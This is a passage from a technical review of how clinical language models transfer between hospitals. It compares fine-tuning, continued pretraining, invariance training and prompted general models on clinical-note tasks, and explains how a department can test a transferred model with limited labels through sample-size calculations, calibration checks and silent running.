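| Pretraining by comparing records, then fine-tuning | .858 | .806 | .066 |
| Training on labels only | .865 | .819 | .055 |
| Invariance training | .867 | .842 | .039 |

Invariance training improved performance at the new hospital by 2.3 points over training on labels only, without reducing performance at the training hospitals. This roughly halved the drop in performance between the training hospitals and the new one. Removing either addition lowered AUC at the new hospital, to .831 without the hospital classifier and .834 without R. A separate classifier could identify the hospital from the encoder's output 72.1% of the time after ordinary training and 39.7% after invariance training.

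Pretraining on hidden events did not help the model transfer, and the pretrained model performed slightly worse at the new hospital than the one trained on labels only. This is consistent with the benefits of pretraining found elsewhere, because pretraining helps most when labels are scarce, and these models had the full labelled data from three hospitals. The pretraining also used no records from the new hospital, whereas the continued pretraining in Toronto and Boston used records from the new site.

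The study is weak evidence for a department that works with notes, because its encoder processes sequences of events from health records collected over time, not free text. Zhang and Li don't name the four hospital systems, report the number of patients, or give confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 2.3-point gain is.

Similar ideas have done less well on text, both in detecting negation with BERT and in Tan's experiments on notes from mixed sources.

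The assumption behind the method is also doubtful for some outcomes. Readmission, for example, depends partly on local practice in admitting patients. And if outcome rates differ between hospitals, removing all information that identifies the hospital also removes information that helps predict the outcome. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of records, and the outcome occurs in 5% of patients at one and 20% at the other. Then 80% of the patients with the outcome come from the second hospital, so even a perfect prediction of the outcome partly reveals the hospital. A strong enough penalty would push the encoder to discard some of the information needed for that prediction.

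Invariance training can't help when hospitals define a label differently. In *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), Chinese radiologists reread CT scans that a public dataset labelled positive for hiatal hernia. Following their own reporting practice, they would have reported a hernia in only 33.9% of them. A model can learn that practice only from local labels.

GreenRFM obtained such labels with little effort by using a language model to extract diagnoses from the hospital's routine reports. Fine-tuning an existing model on local data then raised its average AUC from 70.5% to 82.1% on held-out local cases. The model classifies scans, so the size of the gain may differ for notes. The New York experiments did not include this step of taking a model already trained for the task and training it further on a hospital's own cases.

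### An order for a department with few labels

None of these studies compared all the methods in one department, so we have to use separate results to infer the best order to try them in. It makes sense to start with the method that uses the fewest labels and changes the model least.

If another hospital has a model for the same task, the department should first run it unchanged on some labelled local notes, and correct the predicted risks if the outcome is rarer or more common locally than at the other hospital. Lang1 lost little performance in Boston, which shows that reusing a model this way can be nearly as good as having tens of thousands of local labels. But ClinicLLM failed at the smallest hospital, so the department has to check.

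With about 100 labels, the next step is to train a simple classifier on a frozen encoder. This takes little computing and gives the department a baseline for judging more complicated methods. The Toronto and Boston results support this approach for predicting events from coded records. For extracting details from a note, the eye clinic's results suggest moving quickly to full fine-tuning.

A department with thousands of unlabelled notes and access to the model's weights should try continued pretraining before a large labelling project. This method has some of the most consistent support of any here, with gains in the eye clinic, on London's brain scan reports and on coded records in two countries. It requires computing time but no expert time.

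Once there are a few hundred labels, the department can fine-tune the whole model, or use LoRA if the model is too large for its equipment. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman et al., 2023) found that fine-tuned clinical models with 345 million parameters beat much larger models given only a prompt, even when there were few labels for fine-tuning, although the general models in that comparison are now several years old. If a model for the same task exists, the department should try starting from it as well as from the pretrained weights. It should also repeat each run several times, because results with few labels vary so much.

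Other hospitals' labelled notes are worth adding only if they improve predictions for new patients at a later date, because adding them improved ClinicLLM's results on the easier test but worsened them on the harder one. Invariance training is the lowest priority for a single department, which rarely has labelled records from several hospitals. A hospital group building one model for all its sites is better placed to try it.

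## Whether large general-purpose models remove the need for local labels

A department can also prompt a large general-purpose model with a description of the task, without fine-tuning it. The case for this is that the model's training text already covers most of medicine, so a written definition can replace hundreds of labelled examples. In obstetrics, for instance, a prompted Llama model labelled note sections better than models fine-tuned on intensive-care notes. One objection is that labels contain information nobody has written down, such as how a department's annotators treat borderline cases or which of its patients tend to come back. Many hospitals also can't send their notes to a commercial model, and the models they can run themselves are often much weaker.

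### Small clinical models against GPT-3

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 models in 2023 on three tasks built from Boston hospital notes. In MedNLI, a model decides whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note. In RadQA, it answers questions about radiology reports. In CLIP, it finds the sentences in discharge summaries that call for follow-up and sorts them into seven categories, such as appointments and medication changes. The researchers fine-tuned ten models and prompted the two largest, GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL, trying roughly 10 to 20 prompts.

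| Model | Parameters | Use | MedNLI, accuracy | RadQA, F1 | CLIP, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinRoBERTa (clinical) | 345 million | Fine-tuned | .900 | .759 | .707 |
| GatorTron (clinical) | 345 million | Fine-tuned | .883 | .759 | .690 |
| RoBERTa (general) | 345 million | Fine-tuned | .852 | .684 | .677 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (general) | 11 billion | Prompted | .808 | .602 | .178 |
| GPT-3 (general) | 175 billion | Prompted | .805 | .619 | .146 |

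The small clinical models scored highest on all three tasks, but clinical pretraining explains only part of their lead. RoBERTa, which had no clinical pretraining, also beat both prompted models. On CLIP, it scored 50 points more than Flan-T5-XXL and only three less than BioClinRoBERTa, so training on labels mattered far more than pretraining on clinical text.

Very few labels were enough on some tasks. On CLIP, every model fine-tuned on five discharge summaries beat both prompted models. The exception was RadQA, where the specialised clinical models had only 49 labelled questions and did worse than GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL, whose earlier training had included answering other kinds of questions.

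CLIP is also an awkward test for a prompted model because it labels headings by a rule that a model can learn from examples but is unlikely to guess. Its sentence splitter treats a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" as a sentence, and the heading gets the label of the sentence after it.

### The same test with newer models

Prompted models have since improved greatly. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, tested five newer ones on CLIP. GPT-5.2 did best, with a macro F1 of .570, almost four times GPT-3's score, although the 2023 team had tested GPT-3 on only a quarter of the test set. A BERT model fine-tuned on CLIP's training notes still scored higher, at .668.

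The paper seems to compare scores that measure different things when it concludes that GPT-5.2 beats BERT at the simpler task of separating follow-up sentences from all others. It gives macro F1 scores of .895 for GPT-5.2 and .668 for BERT, but .668 is also BERT's average over the seven categories. For follow-up sentences alone, the paper reports F1 scores of .866 for BERT and .813 for GPT-5.2.

Part of BERT's lead comes from learning the annotators' conventions. CLIP's creators automatically labelled every sentence under "Discharge instructions" as an instruction to the patient. When such a sentence tells the patient to stop taking a drug, a general model may also label it as a medication change, which is sensible but often counts as an error. On medication changes, GPT-5.2 scored .405 and BERT .668. A department that wants a model to follow its conventions has to describe them in the prompt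 or label examples. If it only wants to know which drugs a patient should stop, it might prefer GPT-5.2's answers.

Other errors would matter anywhere. The general models often missed a sentence saying that a patient had started warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for a blood test. The sentence describes the past, but a doctor would understand from it that someone has to keep testing the patient's blood after discharge.

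The prompted models also relied on some labels. Dalmia and colleagues used up to 518 labelled training summaries to choose how many sentences to put in each prompt, and rewrote the prompts several times after analysing the errors. A department with no labels could not have tuned its prompts this way.

### Five predictions at a New York hospital

A discharge summary usually records what follow-up a patient needs, but not whether the patient will be readmitted within a month. Prompted general models have done much worse on predictions of this kind. Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1 with general models on readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, burden of chronic illness and insurance denial.

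| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Mean AUC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Full | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | LoRA | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Full | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | None | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

One task raises DeepSeek R1's average a lot. Without any labels, the model scored 94.2% on predicting death in hospital, only 1.7 points below Lang1. On the other four tasks, it averaged about 67%, compared with about 83% for Lang1.

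Jiang and colleagues suggest that predicting death is different because the warning signs in hospital notes closely resemble those in the published papers and case reports that general models are trained on. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. A note about septic shock and failing kidneys looks like many published cases with known outcomes, while there is probably much less text online about which claims a New York insurer will reject.

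The small Llama model, which had labels but no clinical pretraining, averaged higher on the four tasks other than predicting death than DeepSeek R1, which is 671 times its size and had no labels. The two models had the same average across all five tasks, but Llama's best score on any task was 78.8%, so it must have averaged at least 70.8% on those four. Their equal overall averages therefore don't show that size can replace labels.

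GPT-4o's score is probably too low. The team had no access to its probabilities, so it asked for ten answers about each note and counted how many were "yes". Suppose GPT-4o would answer "yes" 3% of the time for one patient and 1% of the time for another. All ten answers would be "no" 74% of the time for the first patient and 90% for the second. The two patients would usually tie, and the AUC would not reflect the difference between them. This matters most for rare outcomes such as death.

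Note length is a less likely cause of the gap. The team cut notes to 512 tokens for fine-tuning, but giving the general models longer notes did not significantly change their scores.

Lang1 also had an advantage because its clinical pretraining text, its labels and the 2024 test data all came from NYU Langone. The 70-billion-parameter model learned from the same labels, but its pretraining did not include the hospital's notes. This comparison is fair for a large hospital deciding whether to build its own model. A department elsewhere would have to use Lang1 without having its own notes in the pretraining text. On Boston notes, the team compared Lang1 only with models of similar size, and it might not beat a much larger general model outside NYU Langone.

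GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are much less capable than the general models of late 2026. Newer models may well predict hospital outcomes better, given how much prompted models have improved on CLIP. But the 2026 studies that tested newer models, including Dalmia's, measured how well they extract information from notes, so the size of the remaining gap in prediction is unknown.

### Extraction in other hospitals and specialties

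For some facts stated in the text, prompting now works about as well as training a model. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) used five open models to extract details of lung tumours from clinical text without labelled examples. Their F1 scores ranged from .831 to .893. For the type of tumour, one model scored .991, matching a system trained on labelled data. The models were more likely to give a wrong value than to miss a correct one. GPT-OSS-120B found 624 of the 652 correct values, but 137 of its 761 answers (18%) were wrong.

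In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), two readers labelled 380 notes from two American institutions for 29 conditions. *Open AI Models Match Commercial LLMs on Notes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for 46 models. The best open models had F1 scores above 70%, about the same as commercial GPT and Claude models, and performance varied considerably between conditions. If precision and recall were both 70%, a model would miss three in ten of the conditions present, and three in ten of those it reported would be wrong. That may be good enough to find candidates for a study, but not to fill in a patient's record unchecked.

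Results in German are similar. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, the best of 17 models was 78.5% accurate at calculating a patient's burden of chronic disease from a list of diagnoses.

Labels made a much larger difference in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026). Two fine-tuned BERT models had F1 scores of .836 and .841 under a scoring rule that accepted approximate matches. The nine main general models, which were prompted, all scored lower. GPT-OSS-120B, which had scored .883 on lung tumours, scored .265 here.

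Both the languages and the tasks differ. The type of a tumour usually has one clear answer, but marking all the clinical terms in a text depends on rules about which phrases count and which category each belongs to, and those rules are hard to convey in a prompt. On this task, all eight general models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models, but only after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

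*MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on diagnoses and procedures that a discharge summary may only imply. For example, one note never mentions kidney failure but lists three drugs that together point to it. Each of the 823 test items pairs a Boston discharge summary with a diagnosis or procedure, and the model has to decide whether the summary supports it.

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude-fable-5 did best, each with an F1 of .62. Precision is more informative than F1 here, because 352 of the pairs (43%) are positive and labelling every pair positive would give an F1 of .60. The two models had a precision of about 61–63%, compared with 43% for labelling every pair positive, and still found more than 60% of the positives. A small fine-tuned encoder had lower precision at the same recall.

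The test was harder for general models because the team kept only positive pairs that two older general models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, had both judged unrelated. Beating a fine-tuned encoder on these pairs is impressive, but the scores can't be used to estimate accuracy on ordinary notes. All the notes came from one hospital, so the test also doesn't measure transfer between sites.

### Adding an older clinical model without retraining

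Clinical models become outdated quickly because new general models keep outperforming the ones they were built on. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to combine an old clinical model with a new general one without training either.

The method needs three models: the new general model, the clinical model, and the older general model that the clinical one was built from. At each step, the new model proposes its 20 most likely next tokens. The two older models then give each of these a probability, and the difference between them shows how clinical training changed the odds of using that token. The method scores each candidate as follows and picks the highest:

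score = log p(new) + log p(clinical) − log p(older general)

The new and old models divide words into tokens differently, so the software turns each candidate back into text and looks up the first token the older models would use for it.

In one example, the models wrote a treatment plan for a patient who had just had surgery on a blood vessel graft in the forearm. The new model alone would have recommended "cardiac" monitoring, but the combination produced "perf", the start of "perfusion" (blood flow). This could happen if the new model gave "cardiac" a probability of .30 and "perf" .20, and clinical training had left "cardiac" unchanged but raised "perf" from .04 to .10. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so "perf" would score .20 × (.10/.04) = .50, compared with .30 for "cardiac".

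Ronaghi and colleagues combined Qwen3-30B with MeLLaMA-13B, a clinical model built on Llama 2, and tested them on six tasks, using two measures for each task. The table shows one measure per task.

| Task | Measure | Qwen3 alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | Accuracy | .850 | .885 |
| Identifying a note's specialty | Accuracy | .350 | .320 |
| CLIP | Macro F1 | .240 | .224 |
| Treatment plans after surgery | Rated free of risk | 63% | 71% |
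| Summaries of radiology findings | Rated free of risk | 65% | 57% |
| Summaries of hospital stays | Rated free of risk | 30% | 31% |

The combination did better than Qwen3 on 8 of the 12 measures and worse on 4, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The samples were also small, with 200 examples for each classification task and 100 for each writing task. The gain on MedNLI was seven more correct answers. A language model rated risk, although earlier work had checked its judgements against clinicians'.

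The method looks more useful for writing text than for classifying notes. Its macro F1 of .224 on CLIP is far below the fine-tuned BERT model's .668, even allowing for the different samples. It also needs enough memory to hold three models. A hospital could use a clinical model trained on its own notes, which might add local vocabulary, but the study did not test this.

### Privacy and local hosting

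Privacy rules often limit which general models a department can use. According to *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, German hospitals can use only locally run models for this task because of data protection. The researchers' server had three graphics cards with 144 gigabytes of memory in total. They had to rule out Llama 3.1 405B because its weights alone would need about 810 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision.

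Removing names from notes before sending them to an outside company may not protect patients' privacy. Jiang and colleagues warn that a language model may be able to re-identify patients from notes that meet the American legal standard for de-identification.

Some hospitals can run a large model themselves. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed Qwen3-235B on its own premises. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or draft and summarise notes. Staff evidently found the system worth using, but the study did not measure its accuracy.

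Hospitals with less equipment have to use smaller models. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French records at Lausanne University Hospital. The hospital's server had 72 gigabytes of graphics memory. The team gave the models instructions but no examples.

The models were good at finding a plainly stated fact. The team hid two sentences in discharge letters, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", and asked what colour the dinosaur was. The two best models had F1 scores above 99%.

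Large general-purpose models did much worse at finding identifying details in 3,687 records than a French version of RoBERTa that a hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 of its own labelled documents. The table compares two of the general-purpose models with the fine-tuned one.

| Detail, F1 | Mistral-Small | Falcon3 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | .84 | .00 | .95 |
| Dates | .11 | .90 | .99 |
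| Telephone numbers | .06 | .06 | 1.00 |
| Addresses | .08 | .04 | .79 |
| Overall | .33 | .34 | .94 |

Falcon3 found most dates but no names, while Mistral-Small found most names but few dates. Both models can probably recognise such common details, so some of the failures may come from the prompt or from answers in the wrong format, which better instructions might fix. The much smaller fine-tuned model needed no such adjustment.

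The models also had trouble finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters, with a best macro F1 of .35. The team did not report a fine-tuned model's score on this task, so we can't tell from this result how much labels would have helped.

Using a general model with extra medical training did not solve the problem. When the team asked for English translations of 20 letters, two of Phi4's translations contained invented content, compared with 11 from a medical version of Phi4. On CLIP, the medical model MedGemma had the lowest score of the five models that Dalmia and colleagues prompted. Medical training often focuses on answering questions, which may not help a model follow detailed instructions about a note.

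A hospital that trains its own model avoids sending notes outside but has to pay for the training. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of pretraining the one-billion-parameter Lang1 at about $180,000. A smaller model is then cheaper to run, which can offset the cost of training. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* estimated that a clinical model with 770 million parameters would recover its pretraining cost after processing about 40 billion tokens, compared with running a general model with 3 billion parameters. A large Florida health system takes about two and a half years to produce that many tokens of notes, so a single department would be unlikely to recover the cost.

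### Small changes to the prompt

Prompts can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. On MedicalBench, GPT-5's F1 fell from .556 to .325 and its recall from 50% to 24% when the prompt left out an explanation that a note can support a diagnosis explicitly or implicitly. The target diagnoses were the same with both prompts, and someone without labelled notes could easily have chosen the worse one.

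Prathaban, Spaanderman and colleagues, in *Structured Clinical Data Extraction with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, compared six prompting strategies on 15 open models, using seven kinds of pathology and radiology data in three languages. With the best strategy for each model, small and medium-sized models came close to the level of agreement between human experts, although task difficulty affected scores more than anything else.

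To find the best strategy, however, a department has to compare the model's answers with correct ones, which may take far fewer labels than fine-tuning. On 50 notes with implied diagnoses, GPT-5 would find about 25 with the better MedicalBench prompt and about 12 with the other, a difference large enough to detect with so few notes.

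## Testing a transferred model before relying on it

Before a department relies on a transferred model, it needs to know how often the model will be wrong on the department's notes. It can start by comparing those notes with the model's training text, which takes little effort and no labels. The comparison may show where errors are likely, but the department still needs to test the model on labelled notes of its own to find out whether it works.

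### Measuring the distance between old and new text

Khambete and colleagues proposed a measure that a department could calculate from unlabelled notes. They used SciBERT to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which acts like an arrow pointing in some direction. The cosine distance between two sentences depends on the angle between their arrows, u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

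The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The team calculated it for every pairing of a training sentence with a test sentence, then took the median.

They repeated this for all 49 combinations of their seven training sets and seven test sets of cancer, heart and lung sentences. AUC tended to fall as the median distance rose. In straight-line fits, AUC fell by about .05 for the label "yes" and .08 for "no" for each extra .01 of distance. The line for "maybe" was almost flat.

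The line leaves most of the variation in AUC unexplained. Its R-squared, the share it explains, was .35 for "yes", .30 for "no" and almost zero for "maybe". The 49 results also came from testing the same sentences repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence than 49 independent tests.

The distance between training and test sentences can't predict that transfer will work well in only one direction when the distance is about the same in both. The lung model's training sentences had a median distance of .241 from the cancer test sentences, and the cancer model's training sentences had a median distance of .242 from the lung test sentences. But the AUC for "yes" was .74 for the lung model on cancer sentences and .90 for the cancer model on lung sentences.

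No single distance is a safe cut-off for a department, either. The heart training sentences had a median distance of .240 from one another, so sentences in a varied collection can be as far from each other as they are from those of another specialty. A median can also miss a large minority of unusual notes. In an extreme example from Khambete and colleagues, 51% of sentence pairs are identical and 49% point in opposite directions, yet the median distance is zero. A department should therefore calculate the distance separately for each type of note.

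### Two conflicting results on perplexity

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, also needs no labels. Rahman and colleagues calculated it for ClinicLLM by hiding one token at a time and measuring how well the model predicted that token from the rest of the note. The table shows the median perplexity for each hospital beside the AUC for predicting readmission.

| Hospital | Perplexity, random sample | Perplexity, later notes | AUC, later notes |
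|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2.29 | 3.07 | 74.6% |
| Second | 2.41 | 3.01 | 73.0% |
| Third | 2.32 | 2.97 | 69.9% |
| Smallest | 2.14 | 3.01 | 51.2% |

On the later notes, the second hospital and the smallest had the same perplexity, but their AUCs were 22 points apart. The smallest hospital had the lowest perplexity on the random sample, but its perplexity rose by 41% on the later notes, compared with 25–34% at the other hospitals. A rise over time might therefore be a better warning than the level, though four hospitals are too few to tell.

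In the Lang1 study, Jiang and colleagues compared several models on the same tasks and found that lower perplexity went with better predictions after fine-tuning. Rahman's team instead compared one model's results at several hospitals. Perplexity may therefore help a department choose a starting model, but it is a poor guide to where that model will fail. Because perplexity is an average per token, it can be compared fairly only between models that split words in the same way.

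Perplexity is more useful for spotting unfamiliar types of document. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) compared models trained on MIMIC notes with models trained on notes from another hospital, KCH. The MIMIC models predicted KCH notes poorly, while a KCH model did modestly well on MIMIC notes about stroke. Sharing a diagnosis made little difference. The researchers blamed the variety of the KCH notes, which included outpatient notes and letters to patients, whereas the MIMIC notes all came from intensive care. A clinic that gets a similar result has good reason to try continued pretraining.

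### Why familiar notes can still lead to wrong predictions

Distance and perplexity depend only on the notes, so they are best suited to detecting covariate shift. Label shift may hardly affect them. If readmissions fall from 11% to 5% of discharges, only about one note in 17 has to change from one typical of readmitted patients to one typical of other patients, and the two kinds may look much alike.

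Concept shift can change what a word indicates even when the text stays the same. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes an American hospital where COVID-19 made fever weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm.

Unfamiliar text can also be harmless. Khambete's cancer model had an AUC of .90 for "yes" on heart sentences, although the distance between the cancer and heart sentences was one of the largest in the study. If a hospital adds a new paragraph about visiting hours to every note, perplexity may rise without affecting the predictions.

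Researchers have tried to get more out of unlabelled notes by adding labels from the source setting. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, call their method SUDO. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new notes and group them by predicted probability.
2. Take a sample from one group and temporarily label every note in it negative.
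3. Add an equal number of source notes whose true label is positive, and train a classifier to separate the two sets.
4. Test this classifier on other source notes with known labels.
5. Repeat with the sample labelled positive and the added source notes negative, then compare the two test scores.

If nearly all the notes in the group are really negative, the first classifier learns from mostly correct labels and does much better than the second. If the group is an even mixture, both do about equally well, so a small difference in their performance means the predictions need checking.

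The team tried SUDO on notes about cancer patients, with a model that estimated how well each patient could manage everyday activities. The difference between the classifiers had a correlation of .95 with the share of positives in each group of labelled notes, and of .97 with how long patients survived in each group of unlabelled notes. However, the method needs accurately labelled source notes, which another hospital may not be able to share. It also became unreliable in simulations that drastically changed how the two classes related to each other. Since it takes the meaning of the labels from the source setting, it could easily miss concept shift.

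*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* describes another method for estimating accuracy that needs no data from the new site. Across 13 datasets, ordinary testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by an average of 20%, while the new method's estimates came within 4% on average. The data included X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and chest sounds as well as discharge summaries, so the 4% average may not apply to notes. The error in a single department could also be much larger than the average.

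### How many labelled notes to test on

A local test uses a random sample of recent notes that were not used to train the model or choose its prompt and threshold. A department that runs a transferred model unchanged can use all its labelled notes for testing.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC, A, measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases:

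SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both rank above a random negative one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive case ranks above two random negative ones. When planning a test, a team can approximate these as Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A), as *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* does.

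Suppose the true AUC is .75 and the department labels 200 notes, of which 20 are positive. Then Q₁ is .600, Q₂ is .643 and A² is .5625, so

SE = √{[0.1875 + 19 × 0.0375 + 179 × 0.0804] ÷ 3,600} ≈ .065

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error, or about .13, so the department could easily measure an AUC anywhere from .62 to .88. The table gives the margin for other test sets, again assuming a true AUC of .75.

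| Positive notes | Negative notes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | ±.13 |
| 20 | 1,800 | ±.12 |
| 50 | 450 | ±.08 |
| 100 | 100 | ±.07 |
| 100 | 900 | ±.06 |
| 200 | 1,800 | ±.04 |

With only 20 positive notes, labelling ten times as many negative ones barely helps. A department that can find positive cases in its administrative records would do better to test the model on one note each from 100 readmitted patients and 100 others, which would give a margin of .07 instead of .13. It would then have to adjust precision and calibration for the true readmission rate.

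A test with twenty positive notes is still enough to detect a useless model, since a model with a true AUC of .50 would usually score below .64. But the test can't reliably distinguish a model with an AUC of .70 from one with .80.

The formula treats every case as independent, so it may understate the uncertainty when one patient supplies several cases, as *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* points out. Using one note per patient avoids this. The formula may also be less reliable for very small tests. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the full set of rankings and found close agreement overall, but the two tests where the methods disagreed most had only 8 and 16 positives.

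The department should also test the alternatives on the same notes. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) argues that running a model unchanged, fine-tuning it and training a new one can each be the best choice, depending on how the data have shifted, which the user usually doesn't know in advance. The best score among several candidates will tend to be a little too high, because luck helps decide which one wins. Scoring the chosen model on a fresh set of notes gives a fairer estimate.

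### Checking calibration and patient groups

Measuring calibration takes more labels than measuring AUC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 got worse. They made the model perfectly calibrated, but it often looked miscalibrated in individual tests. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

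*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues cite similar rules, including at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a calibration curve. At a readmission rate of 11%, a test set needs about 1,800 notes to include 200 readmissions, so a proper test of a prediction model can need more labels than many departments have for training.

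Riley's team treats these numbers as a starting point and prefers a calculation for the particular model. The user enters the expected outcome rate, the expected AUC and the likely spread of predicted risks. The calculation then gives the sample size needed to measure each of four things precisely:

- the AUC
- the ratio of observed to expected outcomes
- the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme
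- the net benefit of acting on predictions above a chosen threshold

The largest of the four is the minimum sample size. In their COVID-19 example, the researchers wanted a 95% confidence interval for the AUC no more than .10 wide. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, testing a model with an AUC of .75 that precisely would require about 130 positive and 1,170 negative notes.

A department with fewer notes can at least compare the average predicted risk with the observed rate. If 20 of 200 patients return, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 7% to 15%, so a model whose predictions average 20% almost certainly overestimates the average risk. But 200 notes are too few to tell whether its highest predictions are further off than its lowest.

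Results for patient groups are much less precise. Suppose a test set has 100 positive notes and 900 negative ones, and 10 of the positive notes and 90 of the negative ones come from patients over 85. At a true AUC of .75, the 95% margin of error for these patients would be .18 either way. If the department checks 20 groups, one will probably fall outside its 95% range by chance. The department should decide beforehand which groups matter most and label extra notes for them. If it can't, a clinician can read the model's errors in a small group and look for a common cause, such as an abbreviation the model keeps misreading.

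### Why public benchmarks can mislead

A transferred model needs a local test even when it has a published score. Harrigian and colleagues point out that many public datasets for testing clinical language models come from the same records as the models' pretraining text and cover a narrow range of tasks.

The datasets MedNLI, RadQA and CLIP use notes from MIMIC-III, a database of Boston hospital records. A model pretrained on all of MIMIC-III may therefore have already processed the notes in their test sets. It wouldn't have seen the test labels, but it would have been trained to predict the words of those notes, an advantage it wouldn't have on a department's own notes. Even if a developer removes the test notes from pretraining, other notes by the same doctors about the same patients may remain.

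This overlap makes a small lead hard to interpret, though it doesn't guarantee a high score, since Clinical BERT still scored lower than NYUTron on MIMIC-III notes. In the eye clinic, where there was no overlap, Clinical BERT did no better than ordinary BERT.

MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, so it isn't an independent test of a model pretrained on MIMIC-III. A department should check which hospital supplied a benchmark's notes and whether the model's pretraining text included them, and give more weight to results from other hospitals.

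Medical exam questions are a poor substitute for testing a model on the hospital task itself. Jiang and colleagues found that several models that rank highly on MedQA, a benchmark of such questions, did badly at predicting hospital outcomes. The exams test medical knowledge, not the ability to predict which patients will return to hospital.

### Later notes and silent running

The test notes should be more recent than the training notes, because AUC can fall sharply on later notes, as it did at ClinicLLM's smallest hospital. To predict readmission, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 on notes up to May 2021 and tested it on notes from 2024. Some patients appeared in both sets, but the team found that this overlap changed the results by less than one percentage point.

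Testing a model on old notes won't catch every problem with live use. The archive may hold a corrected discharge summary, while the live system sends the model an unfinished draft. According to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, the College of American Pathologists makes a similar distinction for pathology software. Verification tests the software on selected data under controlled conditions, while validation tests the whole process in routine work on real patients' specimens.

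In silent running, the model scores live notes but staff don't see the predictions, and the department later compares the predictions with what happened. NYUTron's live trial was similar.

Hospitals have to run the model silently before staff use it, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a nurse phones a high-risk patient and prevents a readmission, the correct warning will look like a false alarm.

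A ward with 2,000 discharges a year and a readmission rate of 11% would need about five and a half months to collect 100 readmissions, plus 30 days to see whether the last patients return. With an in-hospital death rate of 1.9%, collecting 100 deaths would take more than two and a half years, so the ward would have to measure accuracy on older notes and use a shorter silent run to check that the software works.

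### What current guidance asks for

*Immunotherapy*, a 2026 review of cancer treatment, recommends independent tests of clinical AI across institutions, populations and relevant patient groups before hospitals introduce it. The review recommends that hospitals then monitor AUC or a similar measure, calibration, data quality, results by patient group, safety and signs of drift. Hospitals should also track model and dataset versions, and decide in advance what will lead them to recalibrate, retrain, retest or suspend a model.

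American hospitals can increasingly have their procedures for managing AI assessed. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes a certification from the Joint Commission, a standards group, intended for organisations from large health systems to small rural clinics. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that private groups have been trying to set safeguards while federal regulation lags. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology will assess how radiology facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. These certificates cover how a hospital manages AI, so a department would still have to test each model.

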